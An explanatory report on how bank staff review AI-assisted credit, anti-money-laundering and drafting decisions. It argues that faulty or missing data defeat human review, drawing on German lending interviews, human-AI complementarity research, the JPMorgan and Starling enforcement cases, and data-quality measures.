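# Data Quality and Traceability for Bank Staff Who Decide with AI

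## What does a bank employee rely on when AI advises a decision?

Banks use artificial intelligence (AI) to score loan applicants, flag payments that may involve money laundering, and draft the papers credit committees use to make decisions. In many of these uses, the software advises an employee who makes the decision, and the bank counts on that employee to catch the software's mistakes.

An AI output is anything an AI system produces for an employee, such as a score, alert, recommendation, summary or draft. A reviewer is the employee who must accept, change or reject that output, and an override is a decision that departs from it. Human oversight is broader and covers all the arrangements that let people understand, correct and stop an AI system.

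An employee who reviews the AI's advice relies on far more than the number or text on the screen, and most of it is hidden from them. Other people, often outside the bank, collected the data and built the software, and management decided how much room the employee has to disagree.

### How widely banks use AI

The most recent official UK figures come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey that the Bank of England ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86% of the 196 firms that answered use AI. The share was 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022.

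Those three numbers don't show a reliable trend. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out that both the respondents and the questions changed between surveys, and that the results describe only the firms that took part. The 2024 survey covered only 118 firms, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*. The 86% figure includes insurers, investment firms and other providers as well as banks. A separate government survey from early 2025, cited in the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*, put AI use among finance and real-estate firms at 21%. Firm size probably explains much of the gap. Across the economy, larger firms had adopted AI at more than twice the rate of smaller ones, and in the 2026 survey the top ten respondents accounted for 43% of all reported AI systems, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank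 Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Customers can fairly assume that a large UK bank uses AI somewhere, but not that a small lender does.

Generative AI, which produces text or other content, makes up 56% of the systems that firms reported. Of the 105 firms that completed the full survey, 80% have deployed AI agents, which choose and carry out steps with software tools. These firms mostly use agents to support people who then decide and act themselves. Only 2% have agents with broad autonomy. DIGIT adds that no more than 9% use agents, or plan to within a year, for sensitive steps such as approving customer outcomes or starting payments.

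### Three employees

Three jobs show what that work involves. The loan officer's situation follows field research in German banks; the other two are illustrations.

| Employee and AI output | What the employee sees | What the system received | What reached neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan officer with a credit score | The applicant, the form, the score and the bank's recommendation | The form's fields, the account history and the credit bureau's data | A debt to a private lender who reports to no bureau |
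| Money-laundering analyst with an alert | The flagged payments, a risk score and the customer's file | Payments through this bank, customer records and watchlists | Where the money went after it left the next bank |
| Credit analyst with a paper drafted by generative AI | A finished draft about a company, and the source documents if the analyst opens them | The accounts and earlier papers that a colleague uploaded | Corrected accounts that nobody uploaded |

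The loan officer can ask the applicant questions and may learn something the software never received, an advantage the table shows only in part. The money-laundering analyst usually works from records alone. He can't simply call the customer, because a warning could prompt a launderer to move the money.

The credit analyst faces a different difficulty. A draft paper written by generative AI looks like a colleague's finished work, whereas a score is plainly someone else's calculation. The draft can also contain a figure that appears in none of the source documents, because generative AI composes plausible text and does not simply copy from a file. The analyst can find such a figure only by going back to the accounts, which is the work the draft was meant to save. Legal 500 reports that firms responding to the UK survey named inaccurate output from generative AI among the main risks.

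### One loan application, step by step

*Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) is a study of how German lenders decide on consumer loans of up to about one million euros. The team, led from the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin, held a roundtable with 13 experts and then interviewed 19 people. Ten interviewees worked for lenders, and the others included debt counsellors, staff of the German financial supervisor BaFin and representatives of Schufa, a German credit bureau.

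One bank adviser told the researchers about a couple. The husband had accepted a severance offer from his employer because he was close to retirement. His pension would start in exactly ten months and the severance pay would easily cover the gap, so a sensible lender would want him as a customer.

The couple's application starts with a form. They can fill it in online without help, or in a branch, where a front-desk adviser (the loan officer in the table) helps them enter their finances in the right fields. One banker complained to the researchers that the online forms have no free-text field, so any information without its own field is lost at the first step.

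The bank then calculates an internal rating from the customer's income, expenses and account history. It also obtains an external credit score, usually from Schufa, based on items such as missed payments, the number of credit cards and current loans. The credit bureau gets some of its data from third parties such as mobile phone providers. The loan officer sees the score as a single number.

The bank's software combines all this into a traffic light. Green means front-desk staff should generally approve the loan, and red means they should reject it. Yellow means the software has no clear recommendation, so the loan officer passes the case to a risk analyst, who considers further criteria and can decide largely independently of the software.

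The couple's application would most likely never reach manual review. The software has no field for severance pay, so it records the man as having no income, and the adviser was sure that the result would always be negative. Applications go to manual review when a yellow light marks that the data leave the answer open, but missing data can produce a clear red instead. The couple therefore depend on a loan officer who hears about the severance pay and sees that the rating cannot be right.

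Another banker described such a rescue, in which parents on parental leave got a home loan because an employee found their situation understandable and had everything processed by hand. The sources differ on how far a loan officer may go alone. Züger and colleagues write that staff can depart from the recommendation, or bypass the automated process, in special circumstances. According to HIIG's own summary, *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), front-desk staff have no authority to decide where the data are clear, and decide only in exceptional cases. Both accounts can be right if an officer cannot simply overrule a red light but can take an unusual case out of the automated process. The couple's loan would then depend on whether somebody recognises their case as unusual.

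Human discretion can also hurt a good applicant. The same adviser recalled colleagues in the credit department turning away a business customer because the bank had once had a default in that sector. He said a machine has no such prejudice, which can be an advantage or a disadvantage.

Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) caution in *Human in the Loop im Feld Kreditvergabe*, the longer German report on the same research, that their interviews cover a small part of a complex business and that other lenders may work differently. A more important limit here is that the interviewees described software that follows if-then rules set by management, with no machine learning, though some front-desk staff called it AI. The study is therefore good evidence of how loan officers and analysts divide the work and what information gets lost at the form, but weak evidence of how reviewers cope with a model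 whose rules no person wrote.

### Training data and case data

A machine-learning model uses data both during development and in operation. Training data are the past records developers use to build the model, such as several years of loan records showing who repaid. Case data are the details the model receives about a current applicant. *In data we trust?* (Crisanto, Currat and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, makes the same distinction.

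A data fault is a wrong, missing, outdated or unrepresentative item in either the case data or the training data. The missing severance pay is a fault in the case data. If a bank's past borrowers include hardly any parents on leave, that is a fault in the training data, and the model will have little basis for judging the next such parent. A model fault is a wrong output from case data that were correct and complete. A fault in the training data can cause a model fault, since a model built on unrepresentative records may misjudge an applicant whose own file is flawless.

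The loan officer can check at least some of the case data by asking for a payslip or a severance agreement. She has no access to the training data, and even if she did, she could not read several hundred thousand old loans. A similar gap exists in the German rule-based systems, because management wrote the rules and IT staff programmed them long before the couple came to the bank.

### Reviewing one case and monitoring many

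People can check AI outputs one at a time or in bulk. A loan officer reviews a single application before the decision takes effect. A monitoring team later reviews thousands of decisions and looks for patterns that suggest a problem.

Loan officers and monitoring teams each catch errors that the other misses. A loan officer who meets only two parents on leave in a year cannot know that the model rejects such parents far more often than their repayment record warrants. A monitoring team can find this out if the bank records who was on leave. But the team works with the same recorded fields as the software, so it cannot see the couple's severance pay, which was not reflected in the traffic light either. Its findings also come too late for the first families refused.

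Regulators and banks have doubts about relying on case-by-case review alone. According to Züger and colleagues, the European Commission defined the "human in the loop" as human intervention in every decision cycle of a system, then called this neither possible nor desirable. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that participants at meetings with UK firms in late 2025 said AI agents strain this approach further. Several wanted risk managers to put more weight on testing and monitoring outcomes. However, according to DIGIT, only around half of the firms in the full 2026 UK survey reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems, although 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards.

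### Following the screen

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation when other available information contradicts it. Suppose the couple bring the severance agreement to the branch and the loan officer puts a copy in the file. The light turns red, and she rejects the application because of it, even though the agreement in front of her shows that the red light is wrong.

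The words "other available information" matter. Had the couple never mentioned the severance pay, the same rejection would have involved no automation bias at all, because nothing the officer knew spoke against the red light. A better form would have helped there, and a lecture on critical thinking would not. (Faulty data also weaken the review itself, in ways that go beyond a single missing item.)

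Bank staff can also trust the system too little. An officer who distrusts every red light will approve loans that the applicants cannot repay. HIIG reports that some bank employees did not know whether their system followed rules or used AI, or what its limits were. It warns that such staff may accept recommendations uncritically or question them too much.

### The chain of trust

The term "chain of trust" comes from computer security. When a browser opens a bank's website, the site sends a certificate, a small file that ties the site's name to a cryptographic key. An authority has signed that certificate, and a higher authority has signed the first authority's certificate. The signatures lead up to a root certificate that the maker of the browser or operating system installed in advance. The browser checks each signature and warns the user if any of them fails.

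In a bank decision, a chain of trust is the sequence of checkable links from an original source to the decision, each with someone who answers for it. This is a working definition with no regulatory standing. Writing for supervisors uses a related term, data lineage, for the record of where a data item came from and every change made to it. Crisanto and colleagues suggest that supervisors could expect more transparency about data lineage where a bank depends on outside AI providers. The chain of trust covers the output, the person who reads it and the people who vouch for each step, as well as the data.

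For the couple, the chain of information runs from the employer's severance agreement to the application form, the rating, the traffic light and finally the loan officer, and it breaks at the form.

The comparison with certificates has limits. A valid signature proves who issued a certificate, but a fraudster can hold a valid certificate too. Similarly, an income figure can be wrong even when there is a complete record of where it came from. A loan officer with customers waiting also can't check the whole chain in a fraction of a second, as a browser does, and has to trust other people for most of the links.

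Bank employees often rely on assurances from outside the bank. Third-party systems made up 39% of the AI systems in the 2026 UK survey, and 53% of those that firms rated highly material. Lewis Silkin reports that 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built themselves, but only 24% did so for systems from suppliers. For the highly material third-party systems, 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and on contracts. In such a firm, a loan officer who trusts the bank is also trusting the vendor, and she and her manager may not know whether anyone has examined the vendor's data.

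### Four requirements

To catch errors under these conditions, a reviewer needs four things from the bank: reliable data, understandable output, clear authority and training. Data is reliable when the records behind an AI output are accurate, complete and current enough for the decision, and someone can trace them to their source. Output is understandable when the reviewer can tell what a score, alert or draft means, what it is based on and what it leaves out. Authority is clear when the reviewer knows when to reject, correct or stop an output, and whom to call when a case exceeds that authority. Training should teach the reviewer enough about the system and its typical failures to use that authority.

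Drawing on interviews in Germany, HIIG lists the completeness and traceability of data, the transparency of the system and how much freedom employees have to decide among the influences on credit decisions. It also recommends regular technical training. The FCA reached similar conclusions about authority and training from its work with UK firms. Its examples of good practice, summarised in the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, include clear escalation routes and trained oversight functions. The FCA also found that some firms had introduced AI tools before deciding who was in charge of them. When risks emerged at those firms, staff had no clear way to escalate a problem or challenge a decision.

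## Why do faulty data defeat human review?

Suppose a bank has fixed the problems the FCA found, so its loan officer knows when she may overrule the software and whom to call. Even then, her disagreements with the software will improve the bank's decisions on average only if she knows something about the case that the software never received, or reasons better from the same facts.

Researchers call these advantages information asymmetry and capability asymmetry, terms that *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) takes from work by Hemmer and colleagues. Both help explain complementarity, which occurs when a person and an AI system together decide better than either would alone. The reviewer can be less accurate than the software across a thousand loans and still improve the decisions, provided she can tell which applicant it has misjudged and gets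 that one right.

A data fault can mislead both the software and the person reviewing its output. Suppose an employee types in a monthly income of €5,200 when the payslip says €2,500. The software calculates that the applicant can easily afford the loan. The loan officer reads the same figure and reaches the same conclusion. Careful reasoning doesn't help her, because she is reasoning from the wrong figure. An explanation of the output wouldn't help either, because it would list the high income as a reason to approve. She needs the payslip or a bank statement showing the salary, because neither document depends on what the employee typed.

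### Wrong values, missing values and unseen cases

How likely a reviewer is to notice a data fault depends on what the fault looks like from her desk.

The loan officer can at least see a wrong value on the screen, and she catches it when it is implausible. She would probably have stopped if the employee had typed €52,000 a month for a shop assistant, but €5,200 is plausible.

A missing value is harder to notice. She might ask about an empty field marked "other income", but she has no reason to ask if the form lacks that field. Software may also replace the gap with a definite value, which makes the file look complete. The German bank's system did this when it recorded the man with severance pay as having no income.

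Some cases never reach a reviewer. The money-laundering analyst works through a queue of alerts. If the bank's monitoring system never received a payment, that payment raises no alert. The analyst could judge every alert in his queue correctly and still miss it. Only someone who compares the payments the bank made with the payments the system received would find the missing payment.

### What review does to the error rate

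A made-up example shows how much this matters. The numbers are illustrations, and no bank measured them.

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs and 80 are wrong, 40 because of data faults and 40 because of model faults. A reviewer who works only from the file catches 10% of the data errors, mostly the implausible ones. She catches 70% of the model errors, because the facts in the file are correct and she can see that the conclusion doesn't fit them. That leaves 36 data errors and 12 model errors. The overall error rate falls from 8% to 4.8%, which looks like a success.

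But reviewers also reject some correct outputs. If the reviewer rejects 5% of the 920 correct outputs, she adds 46 errors, and the total error rate rises to 9.4%, which is higher than it would have been with no review.

If she had an independent source, such as payslips sent directly by employers, and it raised her detection rate for data faults to 60%, the total would drop to 7.4%.

| Per 1,000 outputs | No review | Review of the file alone | Review with an independent source |
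|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong because of a data fault | 40 | 36 | 16 |
| Wrong because of a model fault | 40 | 12 | 12 |
| Correct output wrongly rejected | 0 | 46 | 46 |
| Wrong decisions in total | 80 (8%) | 94 (9.4%) | 74 (7.4%) |

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) calls cases where the AI is wrong and the person right the "opportunity", and cases where the AI is right and the person wrong the "risk". In the example, the reviewer who works from the file alone corrects 32 wrong outputs and changes 46 right ones to wrong. A bank that counts only the 32 will think its review works well. The paper therefore measures people's accuracy separately for cases where the AI was wrong and cases where it was right. For this reviewer, those figures are 40% and 95%.

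The example assumes that each wrong output has a single cause, that every error she catches leads to the right decision, that the independent source doesn't change how often she rejects correct outputs, and that all errors are equally harmful. "Data fault" here means a fault in the case data, so errors from unrepresentative training data count as model faults.

The result is most sensitive to the share of correct outputs that she rejects, which is 5% here. If it were 2%, total error would be 6.6% with the file alone and 4.6% with the independent source, so review would help in both cases. With the file alone, review stops reducing total error once she rejects more than about 3.5% of correct outputs. The independent source raises that limit to about 5.7%, so better data also let her make more mistakes before review stops helping.

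The least realistic assumption is that both kinds of error cost the same. A bank may lose far more on a loan it should have refused than on a good customer it turned away, although the customer may weigh those losses differently. In this example, even a review of only the file is worthwhile if each wrong output the reviewer misses costs more than about 1.4 times as much as a wrongful rejection. A bank therefore needs to compare these costs, because its error rate doesn't show whether review is worthwhile.

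The bank also can't tell, while its staff are making decisions, whether they and the AI together do better than either would alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* points out that people can establish this advantage, called complementarity, only once they know the right answers. It may take years to learn whether a loan will be repaid, and the bank may never learn whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

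### Do people and AI make the same mistakes?

The 10% and 70% in the example are guesses, but researchers have measured how often people and AI systems go wrong together.

The best-known work, *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022), predates today's language models. The researchers asked people and several image-recognition networks to identify what was in 4,800 photographs with varying amounts of added visual noise. They used a statistical model to combine the answers of two people, two networks, or one person and one network, giving more weight to confident answers. The model also estimated the correlation between the two members of each pair, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match.

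The correlation was about 0.4 for a person and a network, about 0.7 for two people and between 0.65 and 0.75 for two networks. Pairing a person with a network worked well because they made different mistakes. All six participants confidently recognised some pictures that at least four of the five networks got wrong, and the reverse was true of other pictures. A pair could still do badly if one member was very weak. AlexNet, an older network, was not always a better partner for a person than another person was.

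This is good evidence for capability asymmetry, since the people and the networks had the same pictures and processed them differently. It supports the idea that a reviewer can catch model faults. It is much weaker evidence that a reviewer can catch data faults, because the pictures, though blurred, showed the right objects. If somebody had replaced a photograph of a bear with one of a boat, every person and every network would probably have answered "boat". The participants also answered separately from the networks, whereas a bank reviewer usually sees the AI output before forming a view.

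Newer research with language models is less encouraging. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) ask when a person can be sure of gaining from an AI's predictions without knowing how good it is at the task, a problem that bank staff will recognise. It is enough that the predictions track the truth to at least some minimum degree and that the AI's errors don't tend to go in the same direction as the person's.

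When errors do go in the same direction, the room for improvement shrinks. In the paper's basic model, a guaranteed gain then requires

γ < δ × (noise share of the person's judgement).

Here γ is the largest covariance that the person considers possible between the two sets of errors, and δ is the smallest covariance that the person is willing to assume between the AI's predictions and the truth. Covariance measures how strongly two quantities move together. The noise share is the part of the variation in the person's own judgements that is unrelated to the truth. An expert has a small noise share, so even modest shared error can remove the guarantee.

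Byun and Wilder then compared human forecasts with those of two OpenAI models from 2025, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. One data set, ForecastBench, holds 7,383 human forecasts on questions about future events and trends. The other covers the results of 43 social science survey experiments. The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.963 on ForecastBench and 0.216 on the survey experiments. On ForecastBench, adding the AI forecast to a properly calibrated human forecast brought no measurable gain.

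The 0.963 correlation may be misleadingly high. The uncalibrated human forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.514, about twice the 0.25 that someone would get by answering "50%" to every yes-or-no question, so something in the data set or the scoring may be pushing human and AI errors the same way. Surprising events also cause both people and AI to make wrong forecasts, which raises the correlation even when no one has read a faulty record. The 0.216 correlation is probably a better guide to ordinary judgement, and it leaves more room for people and AI to correct each other.

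A bank might try telling the AI to think differently from its staff. The researchers tested several instructions of this kind. Asking the model to argue against the obvious view cut the correlation to 0.498 on ForecastBench and to −0.338 on the survey experiments. This last combination of instruction and task was the only one of twelve in which a positive correlation became negative. Forecasting isn't the same job as checking a loan file, but the result is evidence against relying on a prompt to produce an independent second opinion.

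### Agreement that proves nothing

Shared data can also mislead a reviewer by making her overconfident. She may treat the AI's advice as separate confirmation of what she already believed, when both rest on the same evidence. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) call this correlation neglect in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*.

Their medical example shows how large the mistake can be. A disease affects 0.1% of people. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of the sick and wrongly flag 1% of the healthy. If only one flag is available, a flagged patient has a 6.5% chance of being ill. If both flag the patient on independent evidence, the chance rises to 83.1%. But if the doctor's flag repeats the AI's because both come from the same laboratory result, the second flag adds nothing and the chance is still 6.5%.

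An anti-money-laundering analyst can easily count the same evidence twice. He opens an alert with a high risk score, looks at the payments and finds them suspiciously large, which seems to give him two reasons for concern. If the system calculated the score mainly from the size of those payments, he has only one reason, and it is invalid if somebody entered the amounts in the wrong currency.

Amin and colleagues measure the problem with an overlap coefficient, the share of the AI's pieces of information that the person already has. With low overlap, even a person who ignores the overlap benefits from the advice. With middling overlap, a weak AI system makes the person's decisions worse, because the harm from counting shared information twice outweighs the benefit of the little new information the AI adds. With high overlap, the best decisions come from the person alone or, once the AI is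 good enough, from the AI alone.

These results come from a mathematical model, not from observing employees. The paper also covers what AI adds to a person, while a bank that relies on review needs to know the reverse. Overlap between the person's information and the AI's matters either way, though. If the software's input already includes every fact a loan officer has, she can contribute only her reasoning.

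### Information that only the reviewer has

If shared records are the problem, a reviewer with her own information should do better. Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022) tested this with house prices in *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*. They asked 664 people in the US, many of whom had browsed homes online, to each estimate the sale prices of 24 houses with the help of a model's prediction.

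Participants could look at eight facts about each house, but the researchers withheld three of them from the model: the quality of materials and finish, the number of full bathrooms and the type of heating. This reduced the model's accuracy from 80.63% to 69.77%. Participants learned the true price after each estimate for the first 12 houses but received no feedback for the last 12, which provided the main results.

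The participants' estimates were on average $17,841 closer to the true price than the model's. People had noticed that the model lacked information, often without being told. In written comments at the end, 80% mentioned at least one of the three facts withheld from it.

The researchers also tested reminders of what the model lacked, hoping they would help. One group got a single notice at the start, another got a reminder with every house, and a control group got neither. The repeated reminders changed how people combined the model's prediction with their own information, but neither kind of notice made estimates significantly more accurate overall. Among people with little experience of house prices, the single notice made the errors larger. Knowing that the model lacks a fact is apparently not enough, because people also need to know how much that fact affects the price.

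Ordinary people used extra information well, which is encouraging for banks, but the conditions were favorable. The withheld facts were accurate and sat in a short table next to the others, and quick feedback taught participants how much each one mattered. A loan officer may have to draw the decisive fact out of a conversation and then wait years to learn whether she weighed it correctly. The experiment shows that people improved on the model, but it had no group that worked without the model, so it doesn't show whether the model helped people decide better.

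Holstein and colleagues cite a related study by Hemmer and colleagues in which participants could also see photographs of the houses. A photograph is closer to what a loan officer learns from meeting an applicant, because much of what it shows would be hard to record on a form.

*A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (2022) simulated a person and a model with access to ten facts between them, and varied how many of the facts were available to both. The results suggest that using both the person's and the model's decisions matters when many of the facts are available to only one of them.

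Adding more reviewers doesn't solve the problem if they all read the same file. When five members of a credit committee review the same draft paper containing outdated accounts, they all check its reasoning, but nobody checks the accounts. Even a member who knows the accounts are outdated may keep quiet. *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams* (2022) describes research on "hidden profile" tasks, in which every team member has some facts in common with the others and some that nobody else has. Discussions tend to cover the shared facts and leave out those that only one person knows. A member who has heard that the company corrected its accounts therefore has to say so, and the committee has to give her a chance to speak.

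This may be one reason for a 2024 finding, cited in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), that human-AI teams perform worse on average than the better of their two members would alone. The 2025 paper proposes measuring how much information the human's decision contains that the AI's has not used, and vice versa. For a bank, that is a more useful test of review than the number of overrides, because a reviewer could override often without bringing anything new to the decision.

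### When the case never arrives

In each of two recent enforcement actions, an entire stream of cases was missing from the data. Both were failures of data coverage, whether or not AI was involved. A simple rule and an advanced model would have missed the same records, because neither would have received them.

JPMorgan has to monitor trading by its staff and clients for market misconduct. According to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC, 2024), which regulates US futures and swaps markets, the bank's securities arm failed to feed billions of order messages from one US exchange into its surveillance systems between 2014 and 2021. JPMorgan said most of the messages came from three large algorithmic trading firms that traded through its access to the exchange.

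Data were missing because staff had not set up certain feeds to bring in everything. JPMorgan compared records every quarter to check that some of its surveillance data were complete, but it left out feeds that came directly from an exchange. It assumed that such a feed was a "golden source" and needed no testing. The exchange's records may well have been perfect, but nobody checked whether all of them reached the surveillance system. JPMorgan discovered the gaps in 2021 while connecting a new exchange.

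An analyst who investigated alerts during those seven years had no way of knowing any of this, because the screen showed only alerts that the system had raised, and the system could not raise alerts for orders it never received.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2024), which supervises US national banks, fined JPMorgan $250 million over the same kind of failure. According to its order, the bank failed to monitor billions of instances of trading on at least 30 venues worldwide. The Federal Reserve added about $98.2 million, according to Sanli (2024) in *JPMorgan Chase Pays $348M Penalties by Fed & OCC*. The CFTC imposed a $200 million penalty but let the bank offset $100 million of it with payments to the other two regulators, bringing the total to about $448 million. JPMorgan told the CFTC that it had closed the gaps by 2023, and the OCC has since ended its order, according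 to PYMNTS's *OCC Clears JPMorgan Chase After Trade Surveillance Program Upgrade*.

Starling Bank, a British app-based bank with no branches, had a similar problem with sanctions. UK banks must not deal with people whose assets the government has frozen, so they compare their customers' names with an official list. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) explains that, because of a configuration error in place since July 2017, Starling's automated system checked individual customers only against listed people with UK citizenship or residence, who made up 39 of the 3,088 names, or about 1.3%. Even if staff had handled every resulting alert correctly, almost the whole list would still have gone unchecked.

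Starling's screening system produced no sanctions alerts for individual customers from July 2022 to the end of January 2023. Because the bank had millions of customers, someone there could have noticed the absence of alerts. But Starling kept no management figures on the number of sanctions alerts or how it changed over time, and it had no formal method for testing whether the screening worked. The staff who handled alerts could not tell whether their queue was empty because there were no matches to find or because the screening wasn't working.

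The FCA noticed part of the problem in March 2021. It wrote to Starling that the bank's policy was to screen against UK, EU, UN and US lists, but in practice it screened only against people known to live in the UK or have links to it. Starling identified the configuration error in its own review almost two years later. When the bank corrected the setting and screened its 3.5 million active customers again, the system raised about 48,000 alerts for staff to examine. Starling also found that at least one person on the sanctions list had opened an account between December 2019 and November 2023.

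The FCA fined Starling just under £29 million for the screening error and for opening 54,359 accounts for high-risk customers after agreeing not to. Starling Bank (2024) accepted the findings.

At both banks, the useful evidence came from outside the alert queue: work on a new exchange at JPMorgan, and a review of the whole screening process at Starling. Training the people who handled alerts would not have revealed either gap. Data standards set how complete a feed must be, but someone first has to measure how much data arrives.

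### Won't a stronger model notice bad data?

AI systems are improving quickly, and the next one a bank uses may catch some of the faults that today's software and staff miss, though not all. A capable model that has both the application form and the payslip can point out that one shows €5,200 and the other €2,500. It can also read every page of a long file without fatigue and flag odd combinations, such as a man of 64 with a long work history and suddenly no income.

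A contradiction doesn't show which source is right, however. If the applicant received a pay rise last month, the payslip could be the outdated document. An error repeated in every document produces no contradiction at all. The payslip, the bank's record and the credit bureau's data may all show the same wrong salary if the employer reported it incorrectly to the payroll provider.

A model also cannot supply a fact that no source contains. For the couple with the severance pay, a strong model could flag the missing income as suspicious and recommend a question, but someone would still have to ask the husband. If the model fills the gap with a guess instead, the invented value is harder to notice than the missing one.

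Amin and colleagues offer a more general reason for doubt. In their model, a stronger AI system draws more information from the pool available to it, but the share of that information the person already has stays roughly constant. That share can change if the pool grows or if people start gathering different information. This is again theory, and it treats progress as the use of more information, which leaves out improvements in reasoning. But the theory distinguishes a better AI model from better access to facts, which banks may confuse when they buy a new system.

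If the bank lets the model read the documents customers upload, or adds a free-text field where they can explain their situation, the model can catch faults it couldn't detect before. That gain comes from the added information, and a weaker model might have captured some of it too. But once the model has the severance agreement, the loan officer no longer has any information that the model lacks, and if the agreement is forged, both will be working from false information.

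Suppose the bank in the earlier example improves only the model, cutting model faults from 40 to 10 per 1,000 outputs while the 40 data faults remain. Without review, the error rate falls from 8% to 5%. The same reviewer, with the same habits and only the file to go on, catches 4 of the data faults and 7 of the model faults, but she also rejects 5% of the 950 correct outputs, which brings the total error rate to about 8.7%. She would have to reject fewer than 1.2% of correct outputs for her review to lower the error rate.

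The independent source alone isn't enough to make her review worthwhile here, because total error would still be about 6.7%. She would also need to be more careful, though with that source she could wrongly reject up to about 3.3% of correct outputs before review stopped helping.

*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* asks why a person should take part in a decision when following the AI would work as well and there are no legal or ethical reasons to involve one. The example suggests that a loan officer can help more by phoning the customer or the employer than by rereading the file. With the stronger model, four in five of the remaining errors come from data faults, and a second reading of the same file will find few of them.

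## When are data good enough to decide on?

If most of the remaining errors in loan decisions come from the data, the bank has to check the data before it assesses the applicant. Crisanto and colleagues define data quality as how well data serve their intended purpose, so the bank has to name that purpose before choosing what to measure.

Five properties matter most for an AI output about a loan. A bank can test each one and report the result as a percentage, though every test misses something.

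| Property | Meaning | A test on loan files | What the test misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The recorded value matches the facts | Compare the recorded income with a payslip from the employer in a random sample of files | A mistake in the employer's own payroll |
| Completeness | Every item the decision needs is there | Count the files with a real value in every essential field, ignoring defaults such as zero | A fact for which the form has no field |
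| Timeliness | The value is recent enough | Count the files whose newest payslip is under three months old | A job lost last week |
| Consistency | The same fact has the same value everywhere | Multiply the monthly income on the form by 12 and compare it with the annual income in the rating system | The same wrong figure in both places |
| Representativeness | The training records cover the kinds of people who apply | Compare each group's share of the training records with its share of current applicants | A group that the bank doesn't record |

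The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, uses a longer list of eight dimensions in its guide to banks' internal models, according to Crisanto and colleagues. The list adds uniqueness, validity, availability and traceability to the first four in the table. Data fail on uniqueness if a customer appears twice under two spellings, and on validity if a birth date is given as 31 February.

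Representativeness isn't among the eight, and it can only be judged across a whole data set. Thousands of flawless files can together misrepresent a bank's customers. Crisanto and colleagues note that women seem much more reluctant than men to share personal data in exchange for better financial offers, and older people much more reluctant than younger ones. A data set built from such offers could therefore be biased against women and older people.

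A bank's records can also be less informative about one group than about another. In an invented example, two groves of applicants each contain 1,000 people, 800 of whom would repay. A model classifies 90% of the first group correctly because they have long credit histories, but only 75% of the second, whose histories are short. If the model is equally accurate for people who would and wouldn't repay, the bank rejects 80 good applicants in the first group and 200 in the second. It could lower its cut-off for the second group, but it would then also approve more people who default, because the model would be no better at distinguishing them from people who repay. More informative records, such as a history of rent payments, might improve the model's accuracy for this group.

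Accuracy is usually the most expensive property to test, since someone has to obtain evidence from outside the file. Banks can check a sample, but a small sample leaves a lot of doubt. If staff check 200 files and find six wrong incomes, the measured error rate is 3%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 6%. Even if they check 300 files and find no errors, the true rate could be as high as 1%. The sample also has to include refused applicants. A bank that checks only the loans it granted will miss the applicants it refused because someone typed their income in too low.

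### Why 98% can be a poor result

Consider a loan form with 12 essential fields, each of which staff fill in 98% of the time. A dashboard that averages the fields will show 98%. But the decision needs all 12, and if the gaps occur independently of each other, the share of complete files is

0.98¹² ≈ 0.785.

About 215 of every 1,000 files therefore lack at least one essential item. To get 95% of files complete, staff would have to fill in each field about 99.6% of the time.

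In practice, gaps are rarely independent. If one careless branch leaves whole pages blank, the gaps fall in the same files, and as many as 98% of files could be complete. If no file has more than one gap, only 76% are complete. With an average of 98% per field, the share of complete files could be anywhere in that range, so the bank has to count them directly.

A bank also has to look at whose files are incomplete. Self-employed applicants have no employer to issue a payslip, so many of the gaps may be in their files. If the bank deletes incomplete files before it trains a model, it could lose much of its data on the self-employed, which would make the data set unrepresentative.

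Default values inflate completeness figures, because a careless count would treat the default "no income" for the man with severance pay as a completed field. Even a careful count would not have found the severance pay. Staff always measure completeness against someone's list of what the decision needs, and that list can be wrong.

### Good enough for what?

Random errors tend to cancel out across a portfolio, but not within one file. Suppose a bank has 10,000 borrowers and its records of their monthly incomes are typically off by €500, some too high and some too low. The average income would typically be off by only about €5 (500 divided by the square root of 10,000), so a risk manager can safely use it in a report. But a loan officer who uses the same records to refuse someone for falling €200 short of the required income may well be wrong.

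The errors cancel out in the average only if some recorded incomes are too high and others too low. If the software records everyone who lives on severance pay as having no income, those errors all lower the average.

Data can also be good enough for deciding on one loan application but not for a risk report. A loan officer can find what she needs in a scanned severance agreement, but the risk department can't add up 10,000 scans. How recent the data must be also depends on their use. The ECB's *Guide on effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2024) treats 20 working days as the usual limit for producing a monthly or quarterly risk report. A bank balance that is 20 working days old may be useless for deciding on a loan today.

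BCBS 239, the main international standard for banks' risk data, follows the same logic. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision issued this set of principles in 2013. Under it, supervisors expect senior managers to set accuracy requirements that reflect how critical the resulting decisions are. An omission or misstatement may count as material if it could influence those decisions.

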